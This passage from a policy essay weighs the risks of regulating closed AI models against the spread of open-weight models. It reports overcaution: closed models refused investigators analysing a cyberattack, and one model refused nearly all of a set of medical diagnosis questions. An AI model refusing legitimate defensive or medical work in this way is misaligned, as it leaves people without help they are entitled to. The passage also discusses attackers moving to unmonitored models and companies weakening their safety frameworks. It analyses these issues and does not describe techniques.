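Closed models' safeguards can also block people who are trying to stop an attack. In July, closed models refused to help Hugging Face's investigators analyse the attack on the company. The refusals delayed the investigators, but they finished the analysis with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that was still available under partial governance. If the law had banned capable open-weight models too, they might have had no suitable tool. The incident is evidence against badly designed filters, and stronger evidence against a ban on open weights, which the signers of the July letter also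 opposed.

Filters on closed models can also block legitimate medical questions. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) tested four closed models on RareBench, a set of medical diagnosis questions. Fable 5 refused 1,115 of the 1,122 questions, while Opus 4.8, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 refused none. Anthropic had said that Opus 4.8 would answer requests that triggered Fable's filters, but in these tests Fable 5 returned an empty response. This filter was mostly an inconvenience, because a doctor could have asked one of the other closed models. If every closed provider used the same filter, doctors would have to go without AI help or find an open model.

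In the invented example from the substitution formula, the rule blocked 42 attacks and avoided 6.3 units of harm. Each blocked defensive use added 0.075 units of harm on average, so the rule would increase total harm if it blocked more than 84 defensive uses, twice the number of attacks it blocked.

A filter could easily reach that number, because legitimate security work is probably much more common than crime. But most blocked requests would delay a defender by only a few minutes, a loss far smaller than the 0.075 units in the example. In Commey's model, restriction reduces defenders' access more than sophisticated attackers' access if the attackers find substitutes faster.

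Giving verified defenders a less restricted model would solve part of the problem. If such a programme reached 60 of every 100 defenders whom the filter would otherwise block, the rule in the example could cover two and a half times as many defenders before it increased total risk. Anthropic's Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak already give verified defenders this kind of access.

But a company has to apply before it needs help, and a small firm may not know that it should. Hugging Face could not have waited a week for an identity check while an attacker was in its systems. Investigators may also be unwilling to send stolen passwords or customer records to an outside provider, even one that has approved their application.

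Approved users can also lose access. When Anthropic suspended Mythos 5 in June, legitimate security teams lost it along with everyone else. The government restored it first to a group of more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove, so foreign defenders had to wait longer. Providers could make approved access more dependable by checking users in advance and offering emergency access during an attack. A capable open-weight model on the defender's own machine is a useful backup for cases these measures don't cover.

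### Do companies weaken their safeguards to keep up?

Governed companies may relax their own rules because their competitors have weaker ones, and some have written policies that allow this. Anthropic's May 2025 policy allowed weaker safeguards if a rival without equivalent protections had passed, or would soon pass, a danger threshold. OpenAI's April 2025 framework lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has changed and announce the adjustment publicly, and it must keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

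These conditions limit how far one company can fall below its own standard, but they don't stop safeguards from weakening across the industry. If one developer weakened its safeguards, a second could lower its own to just above that level. The first could then cite the second's reduction to justify another of its own.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) warn in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that such comparisons could weaken standards across the industry. They scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and Anthropic's was the highest at 34%. Some companies had weakened commitments between versions without clearly explaining why. The scores measure written commitments, so a careful company with a vague framework could score badly.

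Anthropic, the company with the best score, weakened its commitments in February 2026 by withdrawing its promise to pause unilaterally. That change is documented, but it is harder to show that open-weight models caused it. If Anthropic paused alone, it would first fall behind OpenAI and Google, its closest competitors. A binding rule for all the leading closed developers would remove much of the pressure not to pause, even if the rule didn't cover Z.ai.

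OpenAI's release of gpt-oss is a clearer case of existing open models affecting a safety decision, because the company justified the release partly by what those models could already do. But gpt-oss is itself an open-weight model. No company appears to have announced that it weakened a closed model's safeguards because an open-weight competitor had none.

Laws that rely on companies' own frameworks may not prevent such weakening. Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of its published framework. But a company that uses an exception it wrote into the framework has arguably not violated it. Lawmakers could close this gap by setting minimum safeguards themselves or requiring an outside body to approve any weakening of a company's safeguards.

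### Would rules drive customers away or protect the biggest companies?

Some critics say the cost of complying with rules for closed models will drive customers to developers the rules don't cover. Others say OpenAI and Anthropic want rules because their smaller competitors can't afford to follow them. Both could be right, because a safety test might put Anthropic at a disadvantage against Moonshot while giving it an advantage over an American start-up.

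The cost of safety work is unlikely to explain why customers have been choosing Chinese models. Gordon reports that a million output tokens cost $50 with Fable 5 and $3.48 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Even if safety work accounted for 10% of Fable's price, removing it would lower the price to $45, still about 13 times DeepSeek's. As the diagnosis test suggests, a filter might lose more customers by blocking useful work than by raising the price.

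Losing customers to open models would increase total risk if it put enough people beyond monitoring or left closed companies with too little money for safety research. There is no good evidence of either yet. Taboga argues that large American companies keep many of their customers because they offer support, reliable service and integration with existing software that a free download lacks. Moonshot had to stop accepting new Kimi subscribers for a time in July because it lacked the computing capacity to serve them.

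The opposite criticism, that rules protect the biggest companies, is strongest when compliance has a high fixed cost. A $10 million yearly audit would take 0.1% of revenue from a company with $10 billion a year, but 20% from a start-up with $50 million. If the start-up gave up, the large companies would have one fewer competitor and more power.

Lawmakers can avoid much of this by exempting small companies, as California does, but a small company could still release a dangerous model. A government-funded test that every capable model must pass would spread the cost more fairly than an exemption based only on revenue.

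Large companies can also gain from writing the rules. Bove reports that when Fable returned, Anthropic said it would work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common way to score how serious jailbreaks are. A shared standard could help everyone respond faster, but those companies would have an interest in one that suited their own products, so independent researchers and smaller developers should have a say in it.

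The June order is a poor example of rules protecting the leading companies, because it shut down Anthropic's best models and gave Z.ai publicity. But for several days, only organizations the government had chosen could use Mythos 5. If such restricted access lasted for years, governments and a few large companies could have abilities nobody else could match, unless open-weight models stayed close behind.

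### What is documented, what is modelled and what is conjecture?

None of this evidence shows that a rule for closed models has increased total risk. But several of the drawbacks are real, and the table lists the conditions under which each could outweigh the rule's benefits.

| Possible effect | Status | When it could increase total risk |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users move to open models | The growth of open models is documented; safeguards as its cause are conjecture | If many people move and cause more accidents or harm without monitoring |
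| Attackers move out of sight | Documented in individual cases; the net effect is only modelled | If most switch to a model nearly as good, and monitoring would have stopped many of them |
| Defenders lose help | Refusals are documented; the net loss is modelled | If blocked defensive work would have prevented more harm than the blocked attacks would have caused |
| Developers leave safety to the companies that adapt their models | Modelled, but absent from Tsoy's model | If the law sets weak duties only for the companies that adapt models |
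| Companies weaken safeguards to match competitors | The exceptions and Anthropic's withdrawn promise are documented; open-weight competitors as the cause are conjecture | If companies use the exceptions repeatedly and no law sets a minimum |
| Safety costs drive customers to ungoverned developers | Conjecture; the price gap is much larger than any likely safety cost | If heavy-handed filters make closed models useless for ordinary work |
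| Rules protect the largest companies | The advantage from fixed costs is simple arithmetic; a lasting effect on the market is conjecture | If small competitors leave and nobody can check the companies that remain |
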